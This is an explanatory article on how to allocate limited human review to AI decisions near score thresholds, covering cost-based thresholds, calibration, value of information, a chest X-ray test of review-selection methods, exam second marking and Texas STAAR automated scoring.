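# Allocating limited human review to AI decisions near thresholds

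## Scores, thresholds and the shortage of reviewers

Many AI systems make decisions in two steps. A model gives each case a numerical score, and a rule then compares the score with a threshold, the value at which the decision changes. Lenders approve or refuse loans this way, social networks remove posts, and exam boards pass or fail candidates. Human reviewers can catch wrong decisions, but they usually have time to check only a small share of cases, so someone has to choose which ones. A common choice is the cases with scores just above or just below the threshold. There are good reasons for this, but it also has a serious weakness. A model can be badly wrong about a case and still give it a score far from the threshold, so nobody reviews it.

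### From input to decision

Suppose someone uploads a photo with a caption to a social network. A model processes both and returns a score of 0.83 for hate speech. The network has set its threshold at 0.80, so the system removes the post. At a score of 0.78 the post would have stayed up. The distance between a case's score and the nearest threshold is its margin, which here is 0.03. A holiday snap with a score of 0.02 has a margin of 0.78. (The word "nearest" matters where there are several thresholds: an exam with five grades has four.)

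The numbers in this example are made up, but real systems follow the same steps. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model on Facebook and Instagram predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and separate software then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a human review team. The documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used open-source machine-learning library, also separates prediction from decision. Its page *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* treats the chance of rain tomorrow as a statistical question and whether to take an umbrella as a decision. A company can therefore change its threshold overnight without changing the model. The scores stay the same, and only cases that score between the old and new thresholds get a different decision.

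### Two kinds of error, and where to put the threshold

A false positive is a case that the system wrongly flags, such as a harmless post that it removes or a healthy patient whom it sends for more tests. A false negative is a case that it should have flagged but did not, such as a hateful post that stays up or a missed cancer. Lowering the threshold makes the system flag more cases, so false negatives fall and false positives rise. Raising it does the reverse.

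By default, scikit-learn flags a case when its predicted probability is above 0.5. That is sensible if the two kinds of error are equally bad, but they seldom are. In the library's own example of a tumour detector, missing a cancer is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test, so doctors would want the model to flag patients at probabilities well below 0.5. In another of its examples, based on an insurance company's costs, the best threshold is around 0.02.

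*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), the classic paper on unequal costs, points out that it can be right to act as if something were true when it is probably false. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In Elkan's illustration, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by annoying the customer when it refuses a legitimate one. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 4%, but a $20 payment only above about 34%. The threshold depends on the size of the payment, even though the model and its scores are the same.

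When the costs are the same for every case, the best threshold depends only on their ratio. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) shows, for a medical screening model, that the threshold is one third when a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm. Costs are easy to get wrong. Elkan examined the cost table supplied with a well-known German credit dataset, which put the cost of refusing a good customer at 1 and that of refusing a bad one at 0. The bank has the same money after refusing either customer, so the two entries should have been equal. The compilers had counted a lost profit as a cost in one entry and measured the others from a different baseline.

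A case can be close to the decision threshold without having a score close to 0.5. On Elkan's figures, a $1,000 payment with a 5% chance of fraud is a very close call, though it looks safe on its score alone. A tool that prioritizes cases for review by how close their scores are to 0.5 would rank that payment near the bottom.

### What a score of 0.8 means

So far we have treated the score as a probability, which is justified only if the model is calibrated. Of the cases that a calibrated model scores at about 0.8, about 80% turn out positive. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* checks this by sorting cases with known answers into bins by score and comparing the average score in each bin with the share of positives. If the two differ, a second, smaller model can learn to convert the raw scores into better probabilities, preferably from data that the first model did not train on.

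Many models fail this check, and in different directions. Naive Bayes, a simple method, treats overlapping clues as independent evidence, which pushes its scores towards 0 and 1. Random forests average the votes of many decision trees and rarely score near either extreme. In scikit-learn's demonstration, their scores cluster around 0.2 and 0.9. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) cites earlier work in which boosted trees were under-confident and modern neural networks were over-confident.

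Over-confidence moves doubtful cases away from the middle of the scale, so a team that reviews everything between 0.4 and 0.6 will see fewer of them than it should. A team that starts at the threshold and works outwards until its time runs out is less affected, provided the distortion leaves the cases in roughly the right order, as it often does. Elkan noted that naive Bayes tends to rank cases correctly even though its probabilities are too extreme.

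Even a well-calibrated score is accurate only on average. Of the cases that score 0.8, half might be almost certainly positive and the other half little better than a coin toss, and the model would still be well calibrated. A reviewer who sees only the score cannot tell the two halves apart. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* cites evidence that modern classifiers often give the same score to cases whose true probabilities differ.

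### How many cases people can check

The review budget is the number or share of cases that people can check in a given period. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes it with three quantities: the number of outputs that need review (V), the reviewer time a proper review takes (L) and the reviewer time available (C). People can review everything properly only if V times L is no more than C. Ten thousand decisions at six minutes each need 1,000 hours of review, so a team with 50 hours can check only 500 of them. When time is short, people either leave some outputs unreviewed or rush through all of them, and either way they are less likely to catch an error. The paper also argues that the shortage tends to grow because training, tools and hiring add reviewer time more slowly than AI can add output.

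Content moderation already works this way. TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today's report on the platform's disclosures under the EU's Digital Services Act. Automated systems made 94.1% of those removals with no human review. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024. To check every removal, each moderator would have had to review about 28,000 in six months, not counting any uploads the system had left up.

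Software is another example. Developers increasingly let AI agents write changes to a program, which arrive as "pull requests" for someone to approve. In a sample from popular projects, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of the agents' pull requests had either no recorded review or reviews only by other AI agents. Some people may have looked without leaving a comment, so the share that nobody checked is probably lower. The share of projects that merged all their AI-written changes unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). Among projects that skipped some reviews, 69% of the agents' changes to tests were merged unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. People seem to be using their limited time to review changes where they expect mistakes to do more harm.

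An organisation can also start with the quality it wants and calculate how many reviews that requires. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) did this for a model that reads police reports of road crashes in Texas and fills in nine facts about each, such as whether alcohol played a part. To make 90% of the model's positive findings correct, people would need to make 68,049 review decisions a year, of which 20,262 concern alcohol. One report can need checking on several facts, so the number of reports is smaller than the number of decisions.

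Once the review budget is fixed, the simplest way to allocate it is to set a review band, a range of scores around the threshold within which cases go to a person. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, define the band by a lower and an upper cut-off. The system rejects everything below the lower one, accepts everything above the upper one and sends the rest to reviewers. The number of cases in the band depends on how the scores are distributed. In their own system, which decides whether two database records refer to the same thing, nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1. They estimated that sending fewer than 3% of pairs to people would bring its F1, a combined measure of false alarms and misses on a scale from 0 to 1, above 0.985.

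That is a large gain from a small amount of review, but it depends on two assumptions. Muric and Minton did not have the correct answers for these pairs, so they assumed that the model's probabilities were perfectly calibrated and that the reviewers were never wrong. If the model is calibrated, a pair with a score of 0.99 has, by definition, a 1% chance of being a mistake. Only checking such pairs could establish whether this is true, but a review band leaves them out.

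### Three purposes of review

People review AI decisions for different reasons, and a sample that serves one purpose well can serve another badly.

The most obvious purpose of human review is to correct individual decisions, so the best cases to review are those where a person is likely to find an error worth fixing. *PairAudit* (2026) aims to correct more errors with the same budget, and its baseline is to review the model's predictions in order, least confident first, until the budget runs out. Meta orders its review queue by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules.

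Review can also produce labels, the answers a model learns from. Active learning means choosing the cases that will teach the model most, and the usual method is again to pick those it is least sure about. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) compared this method with random choice on three public datasets. With correct labels, picking uncertain cases raised balanced accuracy (accuracy that counts both classes equally), averaged over the course of training, by a modest 1.09 to 1.77 percentage points. On one dataset, other measures got worse, including the share of true positives the model caught at a fixed rate of false alarms. The study was prompted by the concern that cases a model finds hard may also be hard for people, making labels less reliable for the cases this method picks most often.

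The same reviews are often used both to decide cases and to train models. Meta, for example, uses every decision its reviewers make to train its technology. The training data from its review queue will overrepresent severe and fast-spreading posts, because those are what the reviewers see.

Measuring how often the system is wrong requires a different kind of sample, one that represents all the decisions in question. Meta takes these measurements separately from the review queue. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes checking removals by sampling content the company has acted on and having people label each item as violating or not. This sample can reveal false positives but not false negatives, because it contains only content the system caught. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) describes estimating how much violating content the system missed by sampling from everything people viewed. Items in either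 sample need not have an equal chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) covers methods that favour likely violations but still produce an unbiased estimate, because each item's chance of selection is known.

An error rate also needs a clear denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* shows that mistaken removals made up about one in ten of all removals that quarter, and fewer than one in a thousand of all the pieces of content people produced. The first rate is the one that matters to someone whose post has just been removed.

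Estimates from even a well-drawn sample depend on how people label it. The measured share of Instagram views that contained nudity or sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in training and workflow that affected how reviewers labelled the samples.

### An example with 10,000 decisions

One invented example recurs in the sections that follow. A system makes 10,000 decisions, and people can review 500 of them. The decisions divide like this:

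| | Decisions | Share wrong | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a band near the threshold | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Outside the band | 9,000 | 1% | 90 |

Errors are most common in the band, which holds twice as many cases as the team can check. The 90 errors outside it are confident errors, meaning wrong decisions with scores far from the threshold, and they are scattered among 8,910 correct decisions. A real team would know from the start that it had 10,000 cases, 1,000 of them in the band, and could review 500. It would not know the figures in the last two columns, and if it reviewed only cases inside the band, it could learn the 20% error rate there but not the 1% rate outside.

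There are several ways to allocate the 500 reviews. Boundary-proximity sampling takes the cases closest to the threshold, as exam boards do when they re-mark scripts near a grade boundary. In selective prediction, the model decides only the cases it is confident enough about and abstains on the rest. Deferral gives a case to a person to decide, ideally when that person is likely to do better than the model. Ranking by expected harm prioritizes cases by both how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes that the ranking also account for whether a reviewer can do anything about the mistake and what resources the review would take. A random audit selects cases at random, with known probabilities and regardless of score, so some of the 500 reviews would go to the 9,000 decisions outside the band.

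## What one human review is worth

To compare these ways of using 500 reviews, we need to know the value of a single review. This is the expected reduction in loss from having a person check a case, not counting the reviewer's time. It depends on the score, the loss from each kind of error, and the reviewer's accuracy. It is zero for many cases, including some where the reviewer knows more than the model.

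### The formula for the threshold

Suppose a false positive costs c_FP, a false negative costs c_FN, and correct decisions cost nothing. If a case is positive with probability p, flagging it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss from flagging is (1 − p) × c_FP. Leaving it alone is a mistake with probability p, and the expected loss is p × c_FN. The two losses are equal when p is

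t = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

This is the best threshold. Above t it is cheaper to flag the case, and below t it is cheaper to leave it alone.

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula this way and applies it to a student who may drop out of a course. Unnecessary academic support costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000. The college should therefore offer support once the probability of dropping out reaches 100/1,100, or about 9%. However good the prediction is, the college can't set this threshold unless someone has stated what unnecessary support costs.

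Doctors have used the same formula for decades. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a textbook chapter on medical testing, gives it as C / (C + B), where C is the cost of treating a healthy patient and B is the benefit of treating a sick one. B replaces c_FN because missing the disease means losing that benefit. Antibiotics for pneumonia are safe and work well, so the threshold for giving them may be below 10%.

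Language models do not reliably follow the rule without training. Yamin and colleagues asked six small models for a probability, then separately for a decision with the costs stated. The models made decisions that contradicted their stated probabilities, and they changed those probabilities when costs were included, even though the evidence was the same. Training on worked decisions helped substantially. A developer can avoid the problem by taking only the probability from the model and using ordinary software to compare it with t.

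### When a review can change the decision

Suppose a false positive has a loss of 1 and a false negative has a loss of 5, so t = 1/6, or about 0.167. The reviewer has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, meaning they correctly identify 90% of positive cases and 90% of negative cases. Assume for now that the model is calibrated and that the reviewer is equally accurate at every score.

Of 1,000 cases with a score of 0.2, about 200 are positive and 800 are negative. The score is above the threshold, so without review the system flags them all and makes 800 false positives, for a loss of 800.

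The reviewer reports "positive" for 180 of the real positives and 80 of the negatives. About 69% of these 260 cases are positive, so the system should still flag them. The reviewer reports "negative" for the other 740, of which only 20, or 2.7%, are positive. That is far below 1/6, so the system should no longer flag them. The loss falls to 180, with 80 from the false positives and 100 from the 20 misses. The 1,000 reviews therefore reduce the loss by 620, or 0.62 per review.

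Of 1,000 cases with a score of 0.5, 500 are positive and 500 are negative. Flagging them all produces 500 false positives, for a loss of 500. With review, the system makes 50 false positives at a loss of 1 each and 50 misses at a loss of 5 each, for a total of 300. Review therefore reduces the loss by 200, or 0.20 per case reviewed.

At 0.8 there are 800 positives and 200 negatives, and flagging them all loses 200. The reviewer reports "negative" for 260 cases, but 80 of those, or 31%, are really positive. Since 31% is above 1/6, the system should flag them anyway. It makes the same decision whatever the reviewer reports, so the review is worth nothing. Letting the reviewer overrule the model would be worse than no review, because the system would make 20 false positives and 80 misses, for a loss of 420.

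| Score | Best decision without review | Probability after a negative report | Probability after a positive report | Value of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Leave alone | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Leave alone | 0.006 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 0.167 | Either | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 0.20 | Flag | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 0.50 | Flag | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | Flag | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0 |

*The Use of Diagnostic Tests* gives an example of a worthless check. A patient with typical angina, chest pain brought on by exertion, has about a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises that to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most doctors would start treatment at well below 76%, so they would treat the patient after either result, and the test does not help them decide even though it can move the probability by up to 14 points.

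### Why the most uncertain case is not the most valuable

At a score of 0.5, uncertainty about whether the case is positive is greatest, but the decision is easy because flagging has an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 2.5 for leaving the case alone. At a score of 1/6, the case is probably negative, but both choices have an expected loss of 0.83, so a reviewer's report in either direction determines which choice is better.

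Above the threshold, each review saves 0.9 × (1 − p) on average by catching false positives and loses 0.1 × 5p by wrongly clearing real positives. The net value is 0.9 − 1.4p, which falls as the score rises. Below the threshold, the same reasoning gives 4.6p − 0.1, which rises with the score. The two lines meet at the threshold, where the value peaks at 0.67. At scores below about 0.02 or above about 0.64, a review by this reviewer does more harm than good on average.

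Entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, is highest at 0.5 for a yes-or-no outcome and falls equally on both sides. A team that ranked cases by entropy would start with those at 0.5 and treat scores of 0.2 and 0.8 as equally urgent, although a review is worth 0.62 at 0.2 and nothing at 0.8. Ranking by margin avoids this mistake. When the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, so margin and entropy rank the cases in the same order.

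Margin also only approximates the value of a review. A case at 0.05 is closer to the threshold than one at 0.40, but reviewing it is worth only 0.13, compared with 0.34. Because a miss counts five times as much as a false alarm, the scores at which review is worthwhile extend much further above the threshold than below it. A review band of equal width on both sides would leave out some worthwhile cases above the threshold and, if wide enough, include worthless ones below it.

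### Where the idea comes from

Economists call this quantity the value of information. Ronald Howard set out the theory for engineers in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Howard was reacting to attempts to use Claude Shannon's information theory outside communications. Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities, so if losing all your savings and eating whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either carries the same amount of information. Howard argued that a useful measure must also depend on the consequences.

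The paper's main example is a company bidding for a contract. The company's own cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid could be anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. The best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost in advance would add 1/96 to the expected profit, while learning the rival's bid would add 27/96, doubling it. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of costs, but knowing the rival's bid is worth 27 times as much because the company can then bid just below it, or stay out if that bid is too low.

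Howard imagined buying the answer from a clairvoyant who is never wrong, because no real source of information can be worth more. In our example, a perfect review would be worth 0.80 at a score of 0.2, 0.50 at 0.5 and 0.20 at 0.8, so even a perfect review is worth most near the threshold. If either error carries a loss of 1, the value of a perfect review equals the chance that the decision is wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, that chance averages 0.20 inside the band and 0.01 outside it. These figures count only the benefit of correcting the case itself, not anything the team learns about how often the model errs.

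Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, turned the idea into a rule for ordering medical tests. They derived two cut-offs for the probability of disease from the accuracy and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower cut-off, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. The scores of 0.02 and 0.64 in our example are the same two cut-offs for a review that uses no resources, and they move closer together if it uses any. A team can thus calculate the edges of its review band from the harm caused by errors and the accuracy of its reviewers, rather than choose them by feel.

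The rule can be too strict when a test gives more than a yes or no. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that treating graded results as yes-or-no answers leads doctors to test too little. The same may apply to reviewers. An ordinary "negative" from our reviewer is nine times as likely for a negative case as for a positive one, which is not enough to change the decision at a score of 0.8. A report at least 20 times as likely for a negative case would change it. If reviewers can say "I am certain this is harmless", and their certainty is justified, some reviews at 0.8 become worthwhile.

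De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, proved the result for any number of options. Information has value only if it might make a currently best option no longer best, and it is most valuable when it breaks a tie between options. In one of their examples, one of four options is never best, and the other three are best for probabilities below 1/3, between 1/3 and 4/5, and above 4/5. Someone who starts at 1/2 gains nothing from information that could never move the probability below 1/3 or above 4/5. A lender that can approve, refuse or ask for a guarantor likewise has two thresholds.

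### Boundary regret

So far the reviewer has had a known, constant accuracy. Real reviewers are better at some cases than others, and they may have information the model lacks, such as a patient's history. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define what a person adds as the increase in the best payoff anyone could achieve by using the person's decisions as well as the AI's, rather than the AI's alone. The increase is small if the person knows nothing relevant, or if the AI's decisions already reflect what the person knows.

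Guo and colleagues estimate the value of a human review from past cases with known outcomes. They train one model to predict the outcome from the AI's decisions and another to predict it from both the AI's and the human's decisions, then compare the payoffs from acting on each model's predictions. The result is an upper limit because it assumes that whoever combines the two sets of decisions does so perfectly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a similar definition and notes that people may misread the AI's advice or give it too much or too little weight.

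Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, apply this reasoning to individual cases and reviewers. Their measure, boundary regret, is the amount lost by keeping the model's decision after hearing from the reviewer, compared with making the best decision given what both the model and the reviewer say. It is zero if the model's decision is still the best one.

In the earlier example, the model flags a case with a probability of 0.2. After a positive report, flagging is still best, so the regret is zero. After a negative report, the probability is 0.027, so flagging has an expected loss of 0.97 and leaving the case alone has an expected loss of 0.14. The regret is the difference, about 0.84. The reviewer reports "negative" 74% of the time, so the value of review is 0.74 × 0.84 = 0.62, the same as found earlier.

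The two figures match because the value of consulting a person equals expected boundary regret, which Shah and colleagues proved for any finite set of decisions and checked with Lean, a proof checker. A person's report can raise or lower the probability, but the average over all possible reports is the original score. Keeping the model's decision therefore has the same expected loss, on average, after the report as before it. Any reduction must come from reports that make a different decision better.

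The identity is old, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. They add a way to score each case before anyone reviews it, by predicting how likely the reviewer is to give each answer and how far each answer would move the probability. The method needs past cases that the reviewer has read and whose true answers are known. A team that has only reviewed cases near the threshold has no such records for other cases, so its estimates for them will be guesswork.

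### A test on chest X-rays

Shah and colleagues tested the method on 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. Five radiologists had each marked the images for five conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, giving 25 pairs of radiologist and condition. An existing AI model supplied the scores. The team judged each radiologist's readings by treating the majority view of the other four as the truth. They used 30% of the images to calibrate the model and the remaining 350 or so for the test.

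They then simulated review budgets of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The decision on each reviewed image combined the model's score with the radiologist's reading, and the other images kept the model's decision. They repeated this under three reward schemes. In the first, every correct decision earned 1 point, so the threshold was 1/2. In the second, correctly identifying a condition earned 5 points and correctly ruling it out earned 1, so the threshold was 1/6, as in our example. The third reversed those rewards, which raised the threshold to 5/6.

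The table gives the average number of points gained per 1,000 images, compared with no review, for four ways of choosing the images.

| Threshold | Budget | Boundary regret | Margin | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5% | 45.9 | 39.5 | 39.5 | 18.4 |
| 1/2 | 10% | 88.3 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 39.2 |
| 1/2 | 20% | 163.8 | 143.8 | 143.8 | 76.1 |
| 1/2 | 50% | 332.5 | 279.7 | 279.7 | 202.2 |
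| 1/6 | 5% | 51.4 | 49.0 | 42.9 | 31.3 |
| 1/6 | 10% | 99.9 | 96.5 | 76.8 | 53.4 |
| 1/6 | 20% | 191.4 | 188.9 | 148.6 | 108.9 |
| 1/6 | 50% | 411.3 | 416.1 | 295.5 | 266.4 |
| 5/6 | 5% | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 5/6 | 10% | 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 5/6 | 20% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 5/6 | 50% | 2.7 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 |

With the threshold at 1/2, many images had scores close to it, and boundary regret gained 14% to 19% more than margin. At a budget of 10%, boundary regret did better for 24 of the 25 pairs and tied on the other. Margin selects the images closest to the threshold, but it doesn't account for which of them a given radiologist can settle. Entropy scored the same as margin because the two rank images identically at this threshold.

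Margin did about as well as boundary regret at the other two thresholds. At 1/6 and a budget of 10%, the two methods tied for 22 of the 25 pairs. Nearly all the images scored above the threshold, and those worth reviewing were the ones closest to it, which margin puts first. Entropy did worse because it puts scores near 1/2 first. At 5/6 there was almost nothing to gain by any method, since few images scored that high. For 18 of the 25 pairs, no reading by the radiologist could have changed a decision.

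The third scheme also shows why disagreement is a poor guide to what needs review. Shah and colleagues looked at the tenth of images on which the radiologist and the model disagreed most. Boundary regret was zero for 97% of these images with the threshold at 5/6 but for only 11% with the threshold at 1/2, even though the radiologists and their readings were the same. The team also tried choosing the images where the radiologist's reading would most improve the prediction, regardless of the rewards. At a threshold of 1/2 and a budget of 10%, this gained 45.5 points, not much more than choosing at random and far less than choosing by margin.

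A larger version of the test, with six versions of the AI model and eight radiologists for 240 pairs in all, weakens two of these results. At a threshold of 1/2, boundary regret beat margin by only 1% to 6% for budgets up to 20%. At 1/6, entropy slightly outperformed margin at those budgets. With a 10% budget, the gains were 68.5 points for entropy, 66.5 for margin and 82.6 for boundary regret. The earlier calculation suggests why entropy may have beaten margin. When misses are weighted more heavily than false alarms, reviewing a case some way above the threshold can be worth more than reviewing a closer one below it, and entropy favours the higher scores.

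On this evidence, margin is a sensible default, provided the team measures it from a threshold based on costs. It needs no data about reviewers and never did much worse than entropy. Boundary regret is worth the extra work when the team has more close cases than people can check and good records of how reviewers perform on them.

### When the probabilities or the costs are wrong

All these calculations treat the score as a true probability. Shah and colleagues tested what happens when it isn't, using simulated cases for which they knew the correct value of review. They multiplied or divided the odds by about 2.7, which turns a probability of 0.2 into 0.40 or 0.08, and counted how many worthless reviews the method rated as valuable. When the odds were not distorted, the method made no such errors.

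In one simulation, where reviewers could often change the decision, distorting the model's score made about half of the worthless reviews look valuable. Distorting the probability after the reviewer's report had no such effect. In another simulation, one safe option was always best, so every review was worthless. Distorting the model's score did no harm there, but distorting the probability after the report made 23% to 40% of the reviews look valuable. The damage therefore depends on which estimate is wrong and whether the error moves it across a threshold. Shah and colleagues present these results as applying to one level of distortion, not as a general guarantee or an estimate of the errors in their X-ray data. The results also don't include how many valuable reviews the method would have missed.

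Setting the rewards wrong can be just as harmful. In another check on the X-rays, the team ranked images as if both kinds of correct decision had the same reward, then scored the results with the fivefold reward for finding a condition. At budgets up to 20%, this ranking and the correct one picked entirely different images. At a budget of 10%, the average reward per image was 0.839, compared with 0.869 for the correct ranking. Shah and colleagues warn that a wrong or contested set of rewards could also leave some groups with too little review, and they recommend checking which groups lose out before using the method.

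They also state that the method assumes a fixed list of possible decisions and rewards that do not change when a person gets involved, and that it measures the most a review could achieve. The actual benefit depends on whether reviewers finish their work, whether the system combines their answers correctly with the scores, whether staff act on the result, and what the reviews cost. The X-ray test replayed old readings, and no trial in a working clinic has yet shown how much of the gain remains.

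A badly wrong score can also keep a case from being reviewed, and a review may not be enough to correct it. Suppose the model gives a case a score of 0.001, but 20% of similar cases are positive. With the costs in our example, the calculated value of review is zero, so nobody looks at the case. Even if someone did and correctly reported "positive", combining the report with the score by the usual formula would raise the calculated probability only to about 0.009, and the system would still leave the case alone.

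## Exam marking: second marking near grade boundaries

In an exam, the score is a mark and the thresholds are the grade boundaries. Two qualified examiners often give the same script different marks, and near a boundary the difference can change the grade. Scripts near a boundary are therefore the obvious ones to give to a second marker. How many scripts need a second marker depends on how much examiners' marks vary. AI markers can also make errors that put a wrongly graded script well away from any boundary.

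### From marking error to grade error

Suppose the pass mark is 60 and the standard error of marking is 3 marks. A script's true mark is the average of the marks it would get if many examiners marked it. Those marks would form a bell curve around the true mark, with about two thirds of them within 3 marks of it.

A script marked 61 is a third of a standard error above the pass mark of 60. A bell curve centred on 61 has 37% of its area below 60, so there is about a 37% chance that the script should have failed. For a script marked 66, which is two standard errors above the pass mark, the chance is about 2%.

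| Mark | Standard errors above 60 | Chance that the true mark is below 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 50% |
| 61 | 0.33 | 37% |
| 62 | 0.67 | 25% |
| 63 | 1 | 16% |
| 64 | 1.33 | 9% |
| 65 | 1.67 | 5% |
| 66 | 2 | 2% |

The same chances apply in reverse to scripts that fail, so one with a mark of 59 has a 37% chance of deserving a pass. (The calculation ignores how common each true mark is. If most candidates are well above 60, a mark of 61 is more likely to be a harsh mark for a good script, and the true chance is below 37%.)

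The table gives the width of the review band. A board that accepts a risk of up to 5% without a second look should send scripts marked 56 to 64 to a second marker. If the standard error were 6 instead of 3, the band would run from 51 to 69.

The band is less useful when there are several boundaries. If there is a boundary every 10 marks, no script is more than 5 marks from one, and a band of 4 marks on each side covers nine of every ten possible marks. Even a script at 65, midway between two boundaries, has about a 10% chance of belonging in one of the neighbouring grades.

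The second examiner can be wrong too. Suppose the second examiner is as accurate as the first and doesn't see the first mark, and the board averages the two marks. For a script that first got 61, second marking cuts the chance of a wrong result from 37% to about 23%. For a script that first got 66, the chance stays just over 2%, because the second mark would have to be below 54 to bring the average under 60. On average, second marking a script at 61 prevents over 200 times as many wrong results as second marking one at 66.

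### Grade accuracy in English exams

In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira applied this method to exams that pupils in England took in summer 2017, mainly at ages 16 to 18. Exam boards there monitor examiners by including answers that senior examiners have already marked among those they mark on screen, typically about one in 20. The team had 16.4 million comparisons between two marks for the same answer, nearly all from this monitoring. They calculated how far examiners' marks spread around the senior examiners' "definitive" marks for each question, combined these spreads for whole qualifications, and worked out how often the spread would move a candidate across a grade boundary.

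A candidate's chance of getting the definitive grade dipped near each grade boundary and was highest at the two ends of the mark range. Averaged over all candidates, the chance ranged from 96% in one mathematics qualification to 52% in one English language and literature qualification. In every qualification, at least 95% of candidates could expect the definitive grade or a grade next to it.

A narrow review band would work well in mathematics. In one mathematics GCSE, an exam that pupils take at about 16, candidates were practically certain to get the definitive grade unless they scored within a few marks of a boundary. In the English qualification, nearly half the candidates could expect a different grade, so a board would have to re-mark a large share of the scripts to correct most of the errors. Rhead and colleagues point out that matching the definitive grade is a strict test, because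 an essay can deserve more than one mark and the boards record only one as definitive.

Grades were more reliable for whole qualifications than for single papers. If three papers each have a standard error of 3 marks and the errors are independent, the total has a standard error of about 5.2 marks, but its grade boundaries are three times as far apart as on a single paper. A board should therefore measure closeness to a boundary on the final total, where fewer candidates' grades are in doubt.

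### How Texas chooses answers for human scoring

Texas sends answers to human scorers when its scoring software flags them as doubtful, whether or not the student's total is near a boundary. The software scores most written answers in the state's school tests, known as STAAR. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how the agency trains this "automated scoring engine" for each question on answers that people have already scored. The engine must agree with human scorers as often as they agree with each other, and the distribution of its scores must be similar to theirs. The second requirement guards against an engine that gives nearly every answer a middling score.

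The engine scores every English-language answer first. Trained people then rescore at least 25% of them, and their scores replace the engine's. The rescored answers include those the engine flags as unusual, such as answers that are very short, off topic or mostly copied from the passage, and those it scores with low confidence. The agency says these low-confidence answers are often on the border between two score points. People score all the Spanish-language answers.

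The agency also uses the human scores to monitor the engine every day. It does not specify how many of the 25% are selected because of low confidence and how many are selected regardless of it. Only the second group can show how often the engine is wrong when it is confident.

Low confidence in one answer's score is also different from a total close to a cut-off. Suppose a student needs 30 points to pass. One student has 40, and the engine can't tell whether a short answer deserves 1 point or 2. Under the Texas rule, a person scores that answer, although the student passes either way. Another student has 29, and the engine is confident about every answer, so nobody checks them, although one more point would turn the fail into a pass. If review is meant to get passes and fails right, the second student's answers are the ones to check. The Texas rule makes more sense if the purpose is to score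 each answer accurately.

### Why the rescoring figures are not error rates

School districts and parents can ask for a person to rescore a test. Dallas sent in 5,420 tests in 2025, and 35% came back with higher scores, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). In 2024 the district requested reviews of more than 4,600 answers, and about 43% gained points. Across Texas, districts had submitted about 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests by late July 2025. Nearly 6,200 of those scores (28%) had changed, with some requests still being processed by the agency. At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 scores rose, and seven students went from failing their English exam to passing it.

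These percentages do not measure how often the engine is wrong. Districts chose which tests to send and had good reason to pick those most likely to rise, because the agency charged $50 for each test whose score stayed the same and nothing for the rest. Scores also could not fall, so if a second scorer is as likely to go lower as higher, the results show only half the disagreements, all of them as gains. Dividing 6,200 by 3 million gives about 0.2%, which isn't an error rate either, because nobody rescored the other 99% of tests.

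The agency gave a similar reply to a superintendent in West Texas. An official wrote that districts usually submit only tests whose scores have a reasonable chance of rising, that people had given some of the original scores, and that judgements of writing vary no matter who makes them.

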